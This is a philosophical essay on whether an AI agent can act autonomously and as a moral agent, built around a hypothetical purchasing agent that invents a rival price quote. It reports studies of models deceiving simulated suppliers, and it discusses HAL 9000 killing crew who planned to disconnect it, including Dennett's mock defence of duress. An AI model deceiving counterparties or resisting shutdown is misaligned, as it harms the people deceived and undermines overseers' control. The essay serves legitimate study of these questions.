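# How to tell whether a machine acted autonomously and as a moral agent

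## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

An autonomous being, roughly, acts on its own account. A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, and others can hold it responsible for what it does. Adult humans are the standard example of both. Philosophers disagree about whether any artificial system is either, and about how anyone could tell. The disagreement has become practical since companies began giving language models email accounts, budgets and jobs to do.

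In a hypothetical case, a coffee roaster puts an agent that runs on a language model in charge of buying beans. The roaster instructs it to keep the warehouse stocked and get good prices, but doesn't mention lying. The agent writes to a supplier that a competitor has offered the same beans for eight per cent less. No competitor has made such an offer. The agent has just searched its inbox, which contains no other quote. The supplier matches the invented price.

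Models already do this sort of thing in simulations, where no real supplier loses money. The testing company Andon Labs gave three new models $500 and a simulated vending machine each, with a simulated year to earn as much as they could. All three deceived their suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and Claude Opus 5.5 even calculated fake price histories. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the single-player version of the test, scores models by their bank balance at the end of the year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes an earlier run in which Claude Opus 5 invented competitor quotes, the same trick the purchasing agent used.

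The purchasing agent is a language-model agent, which means a language model that runs in a loop with tools. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and it cannot send an email by itself. Tools are ordinary software, such as an email client or a payment service, that runs when the model's output calls for it. The operator, here the roaster, is the person or organisation that sets the agent up and can instruct it. The operator writes standing instructions, which the model receives along with everything else. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the instructions cast Claude as the owner of a vending machine, with the task of making a profit on goods from wholesalers. In the loop, a program passes the model its instructions and the record so far, the model produces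 a next step, and a tool carries it out. The program then adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

The purchasing agent's false quote was a lie in a sense that doesn't depend on the truth about its inner life. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception in language-model agents, defines deception as false or misleading statements or actions that an agent produces in pursuit of its objectives and that misrepresent the actual situation. What the agent expresses must differ from either the information available to it or the real state of its environment. The part about the environment seems loose enough to include some honest mistakes, but that isn't a concern here because the agent had the inbox in front of it. "Objectives" can mean simply the outcomes that the behaviour steers towards.

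### Three questions about one lie

Whether a person directed the lie, whether it was the system's own action, and whether the system acted as a moral agent are three separate questions, and the answer to one doesn't settle the next. People run them together without noticing, usually by assuming that if nobody told the machine to lie, the lie was its own action, and that if the lie was its own action, the machine is to blame.

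A person directs a lie by ordering it, or by setting up the agent so that it will lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test with two settings. In the "instructed" setting, the agent has explicit orders to deny a customer something they are entitled to and to give a false explanation. In the "emergent" setting, the agent has a business incentive that favours the company, but no order to lie. The purchasing agent's lie is of the emergent kind.

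Many cases fall between an order and pure accident, though. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models bargain with each other. In one exchange, a seller that could have gone as low as $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, produced deceptive bargainers when the reward was gain from the bargain. A developer who trains a model this way has not told it to lie, but may still be badly at fault. That fault is negligence or recklessness, which differs from ordering the model to tell this lie to this supplier.

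Even if the records show that no person directed the lie, it might not be the system's own action. A software fault might have pasted the false quote from an old message into the new one. The system would then lack ownership of the action, which is the relation between an agent and an action that makes the action the agent's own. An agent can also own an action that someone else directed. If an employee lies on the boss's orders, the lie is the employee's as well as the boss's.

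Owning an action doesn't make something a moral agent. When a dog steals a sausage from the table, the action is its own in at least one good sense, because nobody prompted the dog and the theft expresses what it wants. People scold the dog, but hardly anyone thinks it has done moral wrong.

### The problem as Gounaris and Kosteletos pose it

In *Licensed to Kill*, Gounaris and Kosteletos examine these matters in autonomous weapons, though they think their arguments apply to any AI system. They separate the debate about whether such weapons should exist, including their usefulness, their possible misuse, what sort of thing they are, and whether they could themselves bear responsibility, from the debate about how to determine that a system "acted autonomously and as a moral person". The second debate is epistemological, meaning it is about how we could know, and it depends on an ontological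 question about what autonomy and moral personhood are and what kind of thing can have them. Gounaris and Kosteletos argue against the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a machine could be to blame for a killing, and they conclude that for now the question can only remain undecidable.

To make the idea of autonomy precise enough to use, they say, one has to answer four questions:

1. What is autonomous agency? That is, which features must an entity have in order to act as an autonomous agent?
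2. How can anyone identify it, and by what signs?
3. Does autonomous action require cognition, and mental states in particular?
4. Does being an autonomous agent bring moral status with it?

Theories of autonomy disagree about which feature it requires, so an investigator who hasn't chosen among them doesn't know what to look for. If autonomy requires long-term plans that guide action, someone investigating the false quote should look for plans that persist from one negotiation to the next. If it requires caring about something, those plans are irrelevant, and the investigator needs evidence of care, though it is unclear what that would look like in software.

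If F is necessary but not sufficient for autonomy, a system that lacked F was not autonomous, but one that had F may not have been autonomous either. For example, the ability to select among alternatives is plausibly necessary, but every chess program has it. Showing that a system was autonomous requires an F that is also sufficient.

Judging whether a machine is an autonomous agent raises the question of definition, even though people often recognise things they cannot define. Goldsmiths identified gold for thousands of years before anyone knew its atomic structure. Gounaris and Kosteletos leave some room for such cases, since they claim only that our view of what a thing is often shapes our view of how to detect it. But the goldsmiths had undisputed samples, and tests that worked on anything that might be gold. The undisputed samples of autonomous agents are all adult human beings, who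 share many features, including bodies, brains, childhoods and language. We would need to define autonomous agency at least partly to decide which of these features a machine can lack and still count.

Everyday judgement varies on whether autonomy brings moral status with it. Gounaris and Kosteletos compare drug addicts with victims of brainwashing or indoctrination. People usually deny that addicts are fully autonomous, and hold them less responsible as a result. They also deny that the victims are autonomous, but usually still hold them responsible for what they do. Perhaps this is inconsistent, or perhaps indoctrination leaves intact whatever responsibility requires. Either way, a finding about autonomy doesn't establish moral agency without a further argument connecting the two.

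### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers and moral philosophers use the same word for different things. Technical autonomy is operating for some time without a person's intervention. Gounaris and Kosteletos give the examples of a machine that runs for a long time between charges and a "fire and forget" weapon that stays on the target its human operator chose. This kind of autonomy comes in degrees. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, arrange the degrees as a ladder according to who controls what:

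| What the model's output determines | What people still control |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Which of the pre-written paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Which tool runs, and with what inputs | What functions the program carries out |
| Which step comes next, and whether to continue | What functions exist |
| New code, which the system writes and runs | Nothing, on this scale |

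The purchasing agent is on the fourth rung. The roaster decided that the agent could send email and place orders, but the agent decides which to do, when and how.

Philosophical autonomy means governing oneself, so that one's actions are one's own in the sense that responsibility requires. In the Kantian tradition, it involves freedom from outside compulsion, such as a gun to the head, and from inner states beyond one's control, such as the effects of a drug. The decision has to come from the person, and in a reasonable manner. None of the rungs on the ladder tests for this. A prisoner under constant guard has very little technical autonomy but may have more philosophical autonomy than his guards.

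Gounaris and Kosteletos use a car whose brakes have failed to show that autonomy is more than the absence of human control. The car is moving and the driver no longer controls it, yet nobody believes it is autonomous. They suggest that the car lacks cognition, which people take for granted in a human being, rule out for an ordinary car, and at least suspect in a "smart" car or a computer. This describes how people think and leaves open whether they are right. It does show that proving the roaster played no part in the lie proves very little about the agent.

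In *Autonomous AI*, Chia, Beck and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction in law. They start from a 2021 Australian ruling that was the first in the world to recognise an AI system as the inventor in a patent application, though a higher court reversed it the following year. They ask whether a system's autonomy justifies giving it legal rights, as human autonomy does for people. To guide how the law should treat such systems, they propose two separate concepts, "Person Autonomy" and "Machine Autonomy". If the concepts are separate, no increase in Machine Autonomy, such as running unattended for longer, would give a system Person Autonomy.

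The Berlin internet institute HIIG has published the view that arguments over the differences between human and machine autonomy lead nowhere, because the parties start from premises too far apart and sometimes merely assert that machines have no free will and so cannot be autonomous. That complaint is fair against anyone who uses "autonomous" to mean "human", since no fact about the purchasing agent could then change the answer. It is weaker against using separate terms for technical and philosophical autonomy, because activity logs can establish the first, and the definitions leave open whether a machine could have the second.

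### Agents, moral agents, patients and persons

"Agent" also has both an industry meaning and a philosophical one. Mitchell and colleagues note that the AI industry applies the word to everything from single-step question-and-answer programs to systems that handle a customer's problem over many steps. In philosophy, an agent is, in general terms, an entity with the capacity to act, and philosophers commonly explain action by the agent's beliefs, desires and reasons. Nobody has shown that AI agents have these, so Mitchell and colleagues prefer to write of a system's "autonomy" rather than its "agency". That choice is slightly unfortunate, because "autonomy" has a different meaning for Kantians. In "purchasing agent", the word has only the industry's meaning.

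A moral agent can do right and wrong and answer for it. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Writers on moral patients usually look for sentience, the capacity to feel, because a being that can suffer can be a victim. In the invented case, the supplier is plainly a moral patient because the lie harmed somebody there. The agent might be a moral agent, a moral patient, both or neither, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

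A moral person has the full standing of a responsible member of the moral community, and accounts differ on what that takes. A company is a legal person, able to make contracts and bear liabilities, because the law treats it as one, but this doesn't change its moral standing. Gounaris and Kosteletos often use "moral status" to mean both responsibility and standing, so when they ask whether autonomy brings moral status with it, the question may concern both. They also insist that a machine's action can be open to moral assessment without the machine being responsible for it. In the purchasing agent's case, one can call the false quote deceptive and unfair to the supplier before deciding whether there is anyone to blame.

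If autonomy or moral agency requires mental states, any test for it runs into the other minds problem, which is how anyone can know whether another being has mental states and, if it does, what they are. For the purchasing agent, the first question is whether it believes or wants anything. The second is whether, if it does, it believed that no rival quote existed and wanted the supplier to think otherwise. The same two questions arise in judging whether a machine suffers, and so whether it is a moral patient.

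## Judging a machine by its conduct: Dennett's case for HAL

On Dennett's view, the purchasing agent's conduct settles whether it believes or wants anything, as far as anything does. If crediting a thing with beliefs and desires makes its behaviour predictable, we can treat it as a believer without first examining what goes on inside it. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020), first published in 1997, applies this approach to blame. It discusses HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and in Arthur C. Clarke's novel. HAL starts making mistakes, and two astronauts discuss disconnecting it. It kills one of them, along with three crew members in hibernation, and the other astronaut, Dave, then removes its memory.

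### A guilty mind without feelings

The essay begins with a 1981 report in a Philadelphia newspaper that a robot arm at a Kawasaki plant in Japan had pushed a repairman against a milling machine, which crushed him. He hadn't followed the instructions for shutting the arm down. Machines kill workers every day, and Dennett thinks this death made news abroad only because readers could imagine that the robot had meant it.

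A killing is murder partly because of the killer's state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*, or a guilty mind. Under the definition Dennett quotes, this can be a purpose, a belief, or negligence, which is not a mental state at all. The definition doesn't require feeling, so someone who kills coldly is no less guilty of murder, and Spock from *Star Trek*, who supposedly has no emotions, could still have a guilty mind. A lack of feeling therefore doesn't by itself excuse a machine. Dennett adds that purposes and beliefs are well-established features of many existing computer programs. Many readers will think this is false until they see that he uses those words in a very minimal sense.

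In his 1976 paper *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs, desires and similar states to it. Predicting behaviour this way is called taking the intentional stance. Someone playing against a good chess computer, for example, can predict its move by assuming that it has information about the board and wants to win, and then working out which move would be rational. The computer counts as an intentional system if this method works, even if there are other ways to predict the move, such as tracing the circuits.

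Very simple things can count as intentional systems. A potted ivy will grow around a corner as if it wanted light and expected to find some there. Loggers in Maine told Dennett what pines "like", and a small fire under an apple tree in late autumn can "trick" it into blossoming. Dennett was happy to call such plants very low-grade intentional systems, and thought this wiser than drawing a line above which talk of beliefs becomes objectively true. The purchasing agent easily qualifies, since anyone who assumed that it wanted cheap beans and believed suppliers match rival offers could have predicted its email. But a tree qualifies too, so a machine must be much more than an intentional system to deserve blame.

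### Who beat Kasparov

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of their 1996 match, and Dennett asks who deserves the credit. Deep Blue found the winning moves, not Murray Campbell and Feng-hsiung Hsu, two of its designers. At one point, with Kasparov attacking its king, it calculated that it had time to take a stray pawn, which Campbell and the grandmasters watching would never have dared to consider. We can congratulate the designers on their work, as we can congratulate Kasparov's teachers and even his parents. But it was Kasparov who went on to win the series, not his teachers, however hard they had drilled him. By the same reasoning, Campbell and Hsu didn't win the first game.

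Dennett says that this is not good enough for full moral responsibility. Deep Blue has no opportunity to do wrong, because its world contains only legal chess moves and it cannot consider cheating. He finds it hard to say what its skeletal beliefs and desires lack within that world, but their limits appear when something outside the game matters. A human grandmaster can deliberately lose a game to save a life or keep a promise, and we might blame one who refused. Deep Blue cannot make that choice because it has no information about lives or promises.

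The purchasing agent falls somewhere between Deep Blue and HAL. The roaster did not compose the false quote, just as Hsu did not find the pawn capture. So if the capture was Deep Blue's, the quote was the agent's in the same modest sense. Unlike Deep Blue, the agent also works in a setting where wrongdoing is possible, because it can lie to a supplier.

### What HAL has and Deep Blue lacks

To act outside chess, a machine would need not only cameras and microphones but also the ability to handle a large volume of perceptions in real time while pursuing many projects at once. Dennett argues that this takes extra layers of control. Some would be rigid routines that coordinate its movements and perceptions. Others would monitor its thinking for bad habits, oversights and dead ends. A machine with these upper layers would have beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires. Dennett calls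 this a higher-order intentional system, and he holds that only such a system can be morally responsible. Deep Blue avoids searching the same branch twice only because its designers fixed that policy in the architecture. It can't notice, criticise and change the themes in its own play.

HAL can apparently reflect on its own mental states. It says of one event that it has never seen anything quite like it, so it recognizes that the event is new as well as reacting to it. It reports a suspicion about the mission that it can't get rid of. It also professes the greatest enthusiasm for the mission, and Dennett asks whether it means this. He places the declaration somewhere between sincerity and a desperate ploy, along with some of the most important things people tell each other.

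Dennett argues that a being that can mean what it says can also say things it doesn't mean. A recorded voice that thanks you for calling is neither sincere nor insincere. Something that keeps track of its own states can vouch for its words, but it can also misrepresent itself to others or to itself. If that is right, a machine's lie is not evidence that it is a mere mechanism, and may even be slight evidence that it is more than one.

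Dennett has evidence about HAL that he would not have about a real machine. Clarke's narrator tells the reader what HAL is aware of, including a conflict between truth and the concealment of truth, and Dennett draws on those passages when he discusses HAL's state of mind. Someone investigating the false quote has the emails and the agent's log, but no comparable account of what the agent was aware of.

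Dennett considers seven ways something like HAL could have come about, from an ordinary man hidden behind the panels to a program that never had a body. He rules out both extremes on practical grounds, since the man would be too slow and writing all the necessary knowledge by hand would take hundreds of person-centuries. He thought the most promising candidate was Cog, a humanoid robot then being built at MIT, which was meant to learn through a kind of childhood. In his view, the body and the childhood mattered only as ways to acquire enough knowledge of human life to be a moral agent. He thought a small amount would be enough, because some people we hold responsible are quite obtuse. If somebody did write the same information by hand, he argued, the resulting program would have the same capabilities and deserve the same moral standing.

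Language models come closest to the bodiless program that Dennett thought out of reach, except that they learned from text instead of having their knowledge coded in. On his own terms, this shouldn't count against them, because he asks what a system can do and treats its history as a practical matter.

### The excuses

Having made HAL a candidate for blame, Dennett asks when we excuse people, because HAL shows signs of fitting several of the excuses.

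The first is insanity. HAL says it is afraid. Its makers may have given it stock phrases for such occasions, or they may have given it states that work as emotions do, by shifting attention and setting priorities. Such emotional states could go wrong as they do in humans, whether from a blown fuse or from the strain of the mission. A confirmed diagnosis should reduce HAL's responsibility, as it would a person's.

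HAL might also have been brainwashed. According to Clarke, HAL was trained as well as programmed for the mission. Training usually makes people more responsible, unless it goes so far that they can no longer think for themselves. For Dennett, thinking for oneself means being able to change one's mind in response to new evidence and arguments. The only sign that HAL had lost this ability is that it made a mistake, although its makers called it incapable of error. Dennett finds this unconvincing because HAL is a heuristic computer. It saves time by cutting its searches short, and any machine that does this can make mistakes.

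Duress, by contrast, excuses people who are rational and have an overwhelming reason to do harm, most clearly in self-defence. Imagining himself as HAL's lawyer, Dennett argues that Dave's attack on HAL was assault, not murder, because Dave removed the memory units without destroying them. HAL may not have understood that disconnection was reversible, in which case its ignorance might be excusable and its trainers partly to blame. If HAL believed that the mission would fail without it, it faced the same dilemma as a person who puts the mission above everything else.

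The essay never quite answers the question in its title. But by offering excuses such as duress, the speech for the defence concedes that HAL is the kind of thing that could have been guilty, since otherwise there would be nothing to excuse.

Most of these excuses would not help the purchasing agent. A slightly worse price for coffee isn't duress, and the agent had searched the inbox, so ignorance doesn't excuse it. Brainwashing is a more plausible excuse. If training had left the agent disposed to bluff no matter what anyone told it about honesty, it would be less responsible and its trainers more so. An investigator could give the agent reasons not to bluff and see whether it stopped, but it would be hard to tell whether the reasons had persuaded it or it had only obeyed.

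### Six conditions of personhood

Higher-order intentionality is necessary for responsibility, according to the HAL essay, but Dennett doesn't claim there that it is enough. For this step Dennett's 1996 draft of *Did HAL Commit Murder?* cites *Conditions of Personhood*, in which he sets out six necessary conditions for being a moral person. He doesn't sort them by what an observer can see, but his examples make that possible:

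| Condition | What it takes | What an observer has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Acting as one's beliefs and desires give one reason to act | Whether predictions that assume it come true |
| Intentionality | Mental descriptions, such as "believes" and "wants", apply | The same predictions |
| Stance | Others adopt a certain attitude towards it | The observer's own attitude |
| Reciprocity | It can take the same attitude towards others | Behaviour, above all deception, that simpler explanations fail to cover |
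| Verbal communication | It means something by what it says | The words, but the intentions behind them only by inference |
| Self-consciousness | It can question its own desires and persuade itself to change them | Indirect signs, such as giving reasons and yielding to argument |

The first three conditions depend on one another, because taking the intentional stance towards something already means treating it as rational. Each of the later conditions depends on the one before it. Communication needs reciprocity because, on the philosopher Paul Grice's analysis, which Dennett adopts, a speaker intends the hearer to recognise that the speaker intends to produce a response. Few people have ever consciously formed such a complicated intention. Dennett concludes that the intentions behind ordinary talk are mostly unconscious, so speakers are not well placed to observe them either.

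The false quote bears most directly on the condition of reciprocity. Under Lloyd Morgan's Canon, a principle from animal psychology, an investigator should credit an animal with no more mind than its behaviour requires. We can explain a dog's begging by saying that it wants supper and believes begging will bring it, without adding that it wants its master to believe it is hungry. Deception is better evidence of reciprocity, because the deceiver gets its victim to act in a way that fits a false picture of the situation rather than the real one.

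Dennett's example is a dog that wanted its owner's chair. It scratched at the front door, and when the owner got up to let it out, it ran back and took the chair. The dog seems to have intended to make him believe it wanted to go out. But if scratching was its usual way of getting the door open, it may simply have learned that scratching makes the man stand up. If it had done something new, such as running to the window and growling suspiciously, that simpler explanation would not have accounted for its behavior.

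The purchasing agent's email can also be read in two ways. The agent may have intended to make the supplier believe in a rival offer, or it may have produced the kind of sentence that tends to come before a price cut in the negotiations it learned from. A stock bluff about a competitor is like the scratch at the door, while a bluff built around something this supplier had said last week would be closer to the growl at the window.

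Even the richer reading wouldn't make the agent a moral agent. Some birds pretend to have a broken wing to lure predators away from the nest. The trick is rigid and instinctive, yet Dennett insists that, from the intentional stance, the bird is as much a second-order intentional system as a human being. To explain why the trick works, we have to mention the predator's false belief, but nothing in the bird has to represent that belief. If birds qualify, second-order intentions in general can't distinguish responsible agents from everything else.

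Dennett's argument depends on self-consciousness, which he explains using ideas from two other philosophers. He takes from Elizabeth Anscombe the idea that people are responsible for an action only if they were aware of it under the relevant description. Without that awareness they can't give their reasons, and someone who can't take part in giving reasons can't be argued out of anything. He takes from Harry Frankfurt the idea that persons have second-order volitions, which are desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Frankfurt calls a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton", and puts all non-human animals and small children in that class. Dennett thinks that acting on a second-order volition requires treating oneself as one would another person, with arguments, threats and bribes.

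Dennett adds that this dialogue with oneself, unlike anything lower on the list, requires episodes of conscious thought. Judging a machine by its conduct is therefore weakest for this condition, which matters most for blame, though it works well for the conditions that plants and chess computers can meet.

Dennett also does not accept that the six conditions are jointly sufficient. Nobody fully meets them if they are applied strictly, and any lower threshold would be arbitrary. The concept of a person is also partly an ideal of dealing justly with others, so evidence that someone knowingly and freely did wrong is evidence against their being a person. He writes that nothing could settle doubts about whether someone is a person, even in our own case. Gounaris and Kosteletos reach a similar conclusion about machines, that the question is undecidable, but Dennett's doubt extends to human beings,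 who still hold one another responsible despite it.

On Dennett's view, the lie was the purchasing agent's own, just as the pawn capture was Deep Blue's. The agent could be to blame for the lie only if it can also examine its drive for a low price and reason its way out of acting on it. A single email isn't enough evidence of that ability.

### Whose explanation counts

Wilson (1984), in *Functionalism and Moral Personhood*, attacks Dennett's theory for starting from what observers find useful. Besides the intentional stance, Dennett recognises a design stance, in which we predict a thing's behaviour from its program or functional structure, and a physical stance, in which we predict it from the thing's material make-up. Observers choose a stance to suit their purposes. Wilson argues that a man who wants your kidneys for his ailing father can therefore take the physical stance towards you,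 and you then fail a necessary condition of personhood. By the same reasoning, if psychologists could explain people entirely from the design stance, they would have no reason to treat anyone as a person. Wilson also thinks the theory counts too many things as persons. A chess machine that misleads its opponent about its strategy can naturally be described as intending him to believe that it plans something, which is already a third-order intention.

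The kidney case can be answered. A thing meets Dennett's definition if the intentional stance *can* succeed with it, and it can succeed with you whatever the thief is doing at the moment. Wilson considers this reading in a note and rejects it as inconsistent with clearer passages elsewhere, but it is the more sensible theory. The point about explanatory skill is harder to answer. Under Morgan's Canon, we ascribe the lowest order of intention that explains the behaviour, and which order that is depends on how good our other explanations are. A supplier who has only the email may need to suppose that the agent wanted to mislead him, while an engineer who could trace the computation might not need to mention wanting. They could both apply the rule correctly and disagree about whether the agent meets a condition of moral personhood.

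### The conditions applied to language models

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, adapts the ideas of Dennett, Frankfurt and others to current systems and proposes three necessary conditions for personhood. The first is agency, which a system has to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. Ward essentially equates this with adapting robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. He seems to equate them too quickly, since it is a little useful to describe the ivy in terms of beliefs and goals, but the ivy hardly adapts in this way.

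His second condition is theory of mind, the ability to have beliefs about others' beliefs, and using that ability to communicate in language. The third, self-awareness, has four parts. A system should know facts about systems like itself. It should recognise which of those facts apply to it and act accordingly. It should be able to learn about itself from internal information, not only from its training data. And it should be able to evaluate its own aims and change them.

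The evidence Ward gathers on language models is mixed. Reinforcement learning arguably makes their behaviour more coherently goal-directed, but irrelevant features of a prompt can still change what they do. On psychologists' tests of theory of mind, which cover false beliefs, irony and social blunders, the best models sometimes did better than people, though their performance varied with prompt wording and training details. On Laine's 2024 benchmark of what models know about themselves, such as when their training data ended, they scored above chance but significantly below the human baseline. In Betley's experiments, models trained to make risky decisions could describe this tendency, although the training data contained no mention of it.

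Ward knew of no tests of self-reflection, the fourth part of self-awareness, and found it unclear whether any current system could plausibly be said to engage in it. He called the evidence on whether any AI system is a person inconclusive. That evidence runs only to early 2025, with GPT-4 among the leading models, and newer models may well score higher on the same tests. Higher scores wouldn't fill the main gap, which is the lack of a test for self-reflection. Self-reflection is close to Frankfurt's second-order volition, the capacity on which Dennett's account of responsibility ultimately rests. Before researchers could test for it, they would have to work out what having it would mean for a machine.

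### Coaches and programmers

Gounaris and Kosteletos think the argument goes wrong much earlier, in the comparison between Deep Blue's designers and Kasparov's teachers. They ask in what sense the two cases are equivalent and pose a dilemma for Dennett.

If the equivalence is ontological, so that the computer is the same kind of thing as the human player, the argument is circular. Dennett credits Deep Blue with the victory because it is related to its programmers as Kasparov is to his coach, but he justifies that comparison by assuming that the computer and the player are alike, which is what the argument was supposed to show. To avoid this, he would have to say what makes a human and a machine equivalent, or separate responsibility from the question of what kind of thing an entity is. Gounaris and Kosteletos doubt that anyone can separate the two, since questions about moral status soon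 lead back to questions about what a thing is.

Suppose instead that the equivalence is functional, meaning that things in the two cases play the same roles, whatever they are made of. On one reading, the computer might play the same role as the player, and the programmer the same role as the coach. That requires some version of functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do. Gounaris and Kosteletos argue that functionalism is unproven and faces serious problems. It tends to define its functions in mental terms, which makes the argument circular again, and it faces the standard objections that a system could perform the right functions without experience or understanding. They also cite Turing's proof that no general procedure can decide whether any given program will ever halt. This objection is weak because it counts against the equivalence only if human minds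 escape the same limit, which nobody has shown.

The analogy might still hold if a coach is related to an athlete as a programmer is to a computer, even though the individuals differ, just as 2 and 4 have the same ratio as 50 and 100. Gounaris and Kosteletos reply that the relationships differ too. A coach leaves an athlete much more freedom than a programmer leaves a computer, and nothing in coaching corresponds to the program. They add that machines that program themselves would have no programmer to compare with a coach. This last point seems to help Dennett, since a self-taught champion shares the credit with fewer people.

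The dilemma does show that the analogy can't establish that Deep Blue has a mind like Kasparov's, but Dennett doesn't need it to. He can rest his argument on the principle that credit for a move belongs to whoever or whatever worked it out, not to those who only prepared the player to do so. This principle covers both cases without making them equivalent. Campbell and Hsu wrote Deep Blue's program, which specified a way of searching but didn't contain the pawn capture.

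How much this principle helps Dennett's case depends on what "worked it out" means. A pocket calculator works out products that its makers never considered, and nobody admires it for that. If the phrase means only that the process producing the answer ran in this machine, the principle is useful for showing where the move came from, but it doesn't establish credit in the sense that goes with praise and blame. If it means that the machine understood the position, the principle assumes a mind, and the argument is circular again. The same ambiguity affects the false quote. Nobody else wrote it on either meaning, but the claim that the agent deserves the reproach needs the higher-order capacities that Dennett brings in later. Whether a machine's programming should cancel its responsibility when a person's upbringing doesn't is a separate dispute.

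### Skill and blame

Gounaris and Kosteletos also read Dennett as arguing from superior performance. On their reading, he credits Deep Blue with beating Kasparov because its programmers would have lost to Kasparov within minutes. They object that nuclear and chemical weapons are far better at killing than the people who made them, but nobody proposes to hold the weapons responsible. One could reply that weapons don't act intelligently, but that would make intelligence the criterion instead of performance.

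Responsibility doesn't depend on performance in humans either. People are often responsible for things they do badly, and some killers with damage to the brain areas that govern social emotions plan their murders very effectively, yet other people treat them as patients with reduced autonomy.

Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same kind of skill. Descartes took an animal's superior performance at certain tasks as a sign that it was an automaton, whose abilities came from the arrangement of its organs and not from reason. Some modern AI researchers reason similarly about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, and treat superhuman performance as a sign of narrow programming. Montaigne thought that animals' superior skills proved them superior to humans and entitled them to moral respect. Dennett, on this reading, uses skill to put machines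 on a level with people. Gounaris and Kosteletos conclude that a criterion that supports three different conclusions is no use for assigning moral status.

They are right about the criterion, but it isn't Dennett's. In his essay, credit goes to whoever found the moves, however well the designers play. A feeble program that lost every game would still be the one that lost them, just as a bad pupil loses his own matches. A bomb doesn't find anything out. Its makers choose the target and the moment, and physics predicts the rest better than attributing desires to the bomb would. More importantly, skill determines only who gets the credit. Dennett's test for moral responsibility is higher-order intentionality, and Deep Blue fails that test even when it beats the world champion.

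Dennett could even agree with Descartes about narrow skill. He remarks that the calm that let Deep Blue take the pawn is an advantage only in the narrow world of chess, and only for a machine that can calculate so fast. Descartes proposed two observable signs of a rational mind, the use of language and successful action in the world. Deep Blue showed neither outside chess. The purchasing agent writes persuasive letters and gets its beans at a discount, so it does rather well on both.

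## Moral agency without a mind: Floridi and Sanders

Dennett makes blame depend on higher-order thought, which is hard to detect from a machine's emails. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) define moral agency so that an agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality" and apply it to animals and organisations as well as software.

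### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders define an observable as a variable with a known range of values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it stands for. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. A mechanic's level for a car might include the state of the engine and the bodywork, while an insurer's might include the market value and the price of spare parts. Adding observables gives a lower, more concrete level, and removing them gives a higher, more abstract one.

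Whether something is an agent depends on the level. A level that records only whether a thing has effects on its surroundings can't distinguish a person from an earthquake. Floridi and Sanders therefore add three criteria:

- **Interactivity:** the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** the system can change the rules by which its state changes.

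"Autonomy" here means less than self-government, and it isn't quite the engineer's sense of running unattended either. A clock has it.

Adaptability excludes the most systems, and it also depends most on the level of abstraction. Floridi and Sanders use the example of Menace, a matchbox device that the computer scientist Donald Michie built to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and plays that move. After the game, the operator removes the beads used if Menace lost, doubles them if it tied, and quadruples them if it won. Eventually Menace stops losing.

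Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent's moves but can't tell whether it learns. Over a whole tournament its play improves, so at that level Menace is adaptive and counts as an agent. Someone who can also look inside the boxes sees that the rule for choosing a move stayed the same and only the number of beads changed. The beads are part of the machine's state, so at this lower level Menace isn't adaptive and isn't an agent.

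### The purchasing agent at two levels

Suppose an auditor can read every email the purchasing agent sends and receives over six months, but nothing else. The agent answers suppliers, and some mornings it writes to one who hasn't contacted it. It also changes how it bargains: after the false quote succeeds, it mentions rival offers earlier in each negotiation, and it stops mentioning them once a supplier asks to see one. At this level of abstraction, the agent meets all three criteria: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability.

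An engineer can see the standing instructions, the record that the program passes to the model at each step, and the model itself. A timer started the morning emails, but the timer is part of the system, so the agent is still autonomous in this thin sense. Its bargaining changed because the record now includes one bluff that worked and one that nearly went wrong, and the model produces different emails when it receives a different record. If nobody has retrained the model, its rule for getting from a record to a next step hasn't changed. For the engineer, the agent is like Menace with the boxes open, so it isn't adaptive and doesn't count as an agent.

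The auditor and the engineer are each right about a different set of observables, so they don't disagree. Once they agree on a set, they can settle the question from the records, without knowing anything about the agent's inner life. At the auditor's level, they could check whether the agent bluffed more often after bluffs that succeeded. The original email wouldn't be enough, because a single exchange can't show that the agent's rule changed.

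### From agent to moral agent

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They defend this low bar with an example of two agents in a hospital, both of which respond to patients, make decisions and revise their methods. One kills a patient and the other cures a patient. One agent is a human and the other is a program, but an observer at this level of abstraction can't tell which is which. If the human counts as a moral agent at that level, so does the program.

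Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on an agent's behavior. A function takes the values of the observables and returns another value, which people compare with a tolerance they agreed on in advance. The agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the tolerance, and evil if any action exceeds it. For an email filter, the value could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For the purchasing agent, it could be the number of quotes it cites that no supplier sent, with a tolerance of zero. The false quote exceeds that tolerance, which the auditor can verify from the inbox. The supplier sees only his own correspondence, so he might work out that he was dealing with an agent but not that it had cited a false quote.

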